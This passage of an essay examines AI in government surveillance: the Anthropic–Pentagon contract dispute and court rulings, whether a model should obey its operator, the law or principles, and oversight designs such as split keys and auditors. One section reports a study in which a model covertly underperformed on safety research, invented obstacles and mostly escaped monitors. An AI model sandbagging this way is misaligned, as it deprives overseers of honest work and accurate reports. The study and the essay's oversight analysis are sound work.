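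Critics also object to companies doing this work at all. The technology lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned in The Straits Times against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, argues in TechCentral.ie that AI companies lack the training and accountability of therapists. Therapists may have to warn the potential victims of a dangerous patient, but they are trained to assess threats and answer to strict professional standards.

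Independent review would meet part of this objection. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told. meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols by April. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) would rather make companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than make them report more users.

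In June the Canadian government introduced a bill that would create a digital regulator and make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harm. Officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. The bill was still a proposal at the end of September, when Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). For now, OpenAI sets its own threshold for going to the police, and no judge reviews a referral before the company sends it.

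## Whom would the system obey, and who could stop it?

A government that ran its own surveillance AI would have to decide whose orders the model follows and how it responds to a bad order.

In the earlier example, an agency buys location records for millions of phones and tells a model to list everyone who attended two protests. Engineers could build the model to obey its operator, to obey any lawful order, or to refuse even some lawful orders, and each version could count as aligned.

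### Obeying the operator, the law or a principle

A model that obeys its operator produces the list. Its obedience protects citizens from a machine that acts on its own aims, and makes blame easy to assign because a court or a newspaper knows which official to question. Beyond that, people depend on that official's decency or on somebody stopping him.

A model that obeys the law would refuse officials who break the rules, such as an FBI agent who asks for an American's messages without the required approval. But it would probably produce the protest list, because the government considers analyzing purchased data lawful. It would have to take sides where judges disagree, as they do over whether searches for Americans' messages need a warrant. Lawfulness also depends on facts the model may be unable to check. Section 702 lets the NSA target foreigners abroad, so an official who wanted an American's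 emails could tell the model that the American was a Canadian living in Toronto.

The operator's lawyers would probably tell the model what the law permits, so a model that always accepted their interpretation would still be obeying the operator.

A model that refuses some lawful orders could decline to make the list, which helps when the law is unjust or out of date. Anthropic trains Claude partly in this way. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, cites the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Claude's training makes it respect values such as privacy and political freedom.

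But the same refusal can block a good order. If police wanted to know which phones had been near two places where a kidnapper left ransom notes, the request would look much like the one about the protests. The model might have only the officer's word for the purpose, and a dishonest officer would claim to be investigating a kidnapping. The company that trains the model also chooses its principles without a public vote, and could in theory teach it to refuse investigations of the company.

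### Barak's tax auditors

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gives an example that could defeat all three designs. In the example, AI agents replace the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, and its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent checks one taxpayer's file honestly and may even find real mistakes, but nothing in the file shows why the agency picked that person.

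A human auditor goes home, reads the news and may realise that the whole office is investigating one party's donors. A language model, Barak writes, "is born at the beginning of a task and dies at its end". Keeping no memory between tasks protects privacy, but it also prevents the system from noticing a pattern in whom it is investigating. Even an agent with firm principles against political persecution would then have no reason to apply them.

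Someone who could see all the audits together might easily find the pattern. Suppose donors to the opposition make up 10% of taxpayers and the agency audits 1,000 people. A random selection would include about 100 donors, give or take 20. If the agency audited 300 donors, chance could not explain it. The donors might be richer than average, and the agency may have good reasons to audit rich people more often, so an inspector would need to compare them with equally rich people who gave nothing. The statistics are ordinary, but the check requires an inspector outside the agency with a right to see the full list.

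### How many people have to cooperate?

Mass surveillance used to need many willing people. Barak notes that authoritarian regimes relied on large, obedient bureaucracies, and that the KGB went through several purges to keep its staff loyal. AI agents could do the same work without leaking, blowing the whistle or disobeying an illegal order.

The US Army's domestic intelligence programme had about 1,500 agents when a former captain exposed it. Suppose each person in such a programme has a one in 1,000 chance per year of going to a journalist (an invented figure). If 1,500 people decide independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 78%. If AI let 30 people run the programme, that chance would fall to 3%.

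Human refusal was never a complete protection, as the Stasi's 91,000 employees show. But training a model to refuse bad orders would not fully replace it, because copies of a model tend to behave alike. Among 1,500 officers who receive a disgraceful order, some will comply, some will stall and one may call a reporter. An operator who finds wording that gets one copy of a model to comply can use it on all of them. An operator who can retrain the model could remove the refusal.

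### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a supplier can limit what a government does with its AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

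Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of its AI model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude might collect more about them than the user intended. He also said that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services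 include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

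Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even dealings unrelated to defence.

On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

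### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. Barak, who says he speaks only for himself, describes an explicit understanding that the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data about Americans. The mention of commercial data is valuable because officials do not normally count buying such data as mass domestic surveillance. The contract also prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons.

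The deal initially left out the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and OpenAI's leaders promised to announce any change. It has never covered the FBI or immigration authorities, and it does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners.

On this account, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that closely resemble the ones it punished Anthropic for keeping. The exact wording may explain why it treated the two companies differently, but OpenAI has published only excerpts.

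Barak thinks enforcement matters more than wording. OpenAI can build its own safeguards around the model and send its engineers to work with the Pentagon. He argues that even imperfect safeguards can prevent mass surveillance because of its scale. If an agency sent a million improper requests, safeguards that caught only 1% would still raise 10,000 alarms. But this works only if individual requests look suspicious, and in Barak's own tax example none of them do. According to an article filed in the court case, Amodei dismissed the safeguards to his staff as "safety theater".

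### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply chain risk under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
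| Did Anthropic create one? | No | The Pentagon had ample support for thinking so |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Result | Struck down that designation and the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts |

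Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but, in her view, could not try to ruin one for criticising the government. She noted that the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not alter a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. The ban on mass surveillance was therefore only a promise, and Anthropic could not directly check whether the Pentagon was keeping it.

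The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start, declining in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on how Anthropic trains its models. Built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

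The evidence for both incidents is thin. One refusal that the government cited repeatedly involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude to another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

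Still, the judges disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin was right that Anthropic could not interfere with a model it had already delivered. But nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, so each improvement means installing a newly trained model, and Anthropic could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, though it may not find everything. That risk justifies caution, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

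The law before the D.C. Circuit also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Under that definition, a company that openly builds a safety limit into its product can legally be a supply chain risk, just as a saboteur can.

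Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that was open about its restrictions.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreigners to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court rehears the case and changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

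### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's best argument is about democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, says a company may decline the government's business but cannot both become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas took a similar view, stating that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

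Michael gave the court an example of how such a veto might work. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be alarming for an army in combat. Lin treated the statement as an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

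Anthropic's best argument is that nobody should have to build tools for watching their fellow citizens. A supplier that refuses does not stop the government from hiring another, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Using the Defense Production Act would have gone much further, by compelling Anthropic to provide its services for uses it had rejected. A government with that power could override the last people able to refuse to help with surveillance, at a time when AI was making most of the others unnecessary.

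Thayer's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Voters can judge how a government fights a war and replace it if they disapprove. But mass surveillance may discourage voters from meeting, organising and reading freely, so winning an election is a weaker reason to let a government watch them. A narrow limit on surveillance at home also interferes much less with military command than letting a company approve individual operations would.

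A supplier's refusal is still not a reliable safeguard. By May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with eight other companies, and an intelligence agency can run downloadable models without any supplier's permission. One refusal changes little when many companies offer similar models. If only one company had a model good enough for the job, its refusal could protect everybody, but a few executives would then hold the kind of unchecked power that republicans object to in a government. One can reasonably defend Anthropic's right to refuse without wanting the public's privacy to depend on whether it does.

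### Can anyone trust a model to obey or refuse?

Current AI models cannot be fully trusted to carry out instructions. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers described the work as improving AI capabilities, but about 10% when they described it as safety research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

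The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks seemed unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing them would arguably have been right. The monitors meant to catch such behaviour mostly missed it.

These tasks had nothing to do with surveillance or war, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment partly supports the Pentagon's general worry, because a model with doubts about an order might appear to comply while doing the job badly. If police used such a model to look for a kidnapper, they might never learn that it had held back. The finding does not show that Anthropic was a special risk, however, since the model came from OpenAI, whose technology the Pentagon accepted.

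A model that secretly did worse work when told to list dissidents would be bad for citizens too. It would probably still find many of the dissidents, and it would leave no refusal on record to warn a judge or journalist that somebody had given the order. Open refusal is better for everyone, because the operator knows the model has refused and can correct it, replace it or go to court.

Models also help with requests they should refuse, as ChatGPT did with most of Hussain's. Good behaviour in one version is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap between the two kinds of research, but GPT-6 Astra did. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

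Government lawyers have argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Rao similarly called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If the Pentagon cannot tell whether a model will follow its orders, the public is even less able to tell whether a secret surveillance model will stay within its limits.

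### Laws and courts

A law against AI mass surveillance would answer the complaint about private vetoes, because elected representatives would set the limit. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of American individuals or groups. Slotkin, whose bill has not passed, argues that the clash with Anthropic might not have happened if such limits had already been law.

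Congress could also act through the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would require human judgment in the use of force and a database of AI failures, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) finds it less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate had failed to open debate eight days earlier, in a 50–46 vote. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies military spending and possible further action against Iran as the main obstacles to a final bill. Congress had not finished the bill by the start of December.

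Incident reports would be useful when a model malfunctions, but they would probably not cover the protest list, because a model that produced it correctly would have worked as ordered.

Courts can stop unlawful surveillance only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue in two courts at once. A person on a secret protest list probably wouldn't know they were on it, and *Laird v. Tatum* makes it hard to sue over a chilling effect alone. Neither ruling in Anthropic's lawsuits settled whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance, because both were about how the government had treated a supplier.

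### Keys, auditors and expiry dates

Dividing control of the system's keys among several institutions could stop an abuse before it happens. The hardware could be designed to run a new question only after a court, the agency and an opposition-led committee of parliament had each approved it with a separate cryptographic key. Suppose each would wrongly approve an abusive question 20% of the time. All three would approve it only 0.8% of the time if they decide independently, but 20% of the time if they all do what the president wants. Requiring three approvals also slows the response to a real emergency, and one stubborn key holder could block a justified search.

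Outside auditors could look for what the key holders missed. They would need the complete record of questions, results and targets to spot a pattern like the one in the tax audits. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review of the phone-records programme showed that such access can work. Barak suggests that AI can expand oversight just as it expands surveillance, and a model could read more logs than a small team of inspectors. The auditing model should come from a different developer than the model it checks, since copies of the same model may overlook the same abuse.

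Governments can weaken auditors by cutting their funding. The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work as expected. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A sunset clause, which ends a programme on a fixed date unless parliament renews it, makes politicians defend the programme again in public. But it limits surveillance only if collection stops on that date, and collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. A surveillance AI could have a stricter limit if its hardware would not run without a new key from parliament every year. Members might still issue the key routinely, especially if the agency warned them that they would be blamed for the next attack.

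### Who watches the watchers?

Each of these checks shifts some trust to someone else. The key holders need someone to watch for collusion, the auditors need protection from the people they audit, and parliament may not want to know what it has authorised. Cryptography can prove that three keys were used to approve a question, but not that the key holders had good reasons.

Adding watchers can make abuse harder, even though they need watching too. They can check one another, so that nobody sits at the top of a chain and answers to no one. An auditor can report a key holder to parliament, a court can order a minister to give the auditor the logs, and voters can replace a parliament that ignores the auditor's findings. This arrangement fails if one leader can appoint or dismiss most of the people in it, or if secrecy keeps the findings from voters.

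A practical way to compare designs is to count how many people would have to cooperate to turn the system against the public, and how many of them depend on the same leader. With an obedient model and a single operator, one person might be enough. Independent key holders, auditors who can publish, and hardware that stops working on a set date would raise the number to perhaps a dozen. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of people to cooperate, but they all answered to the same minister.
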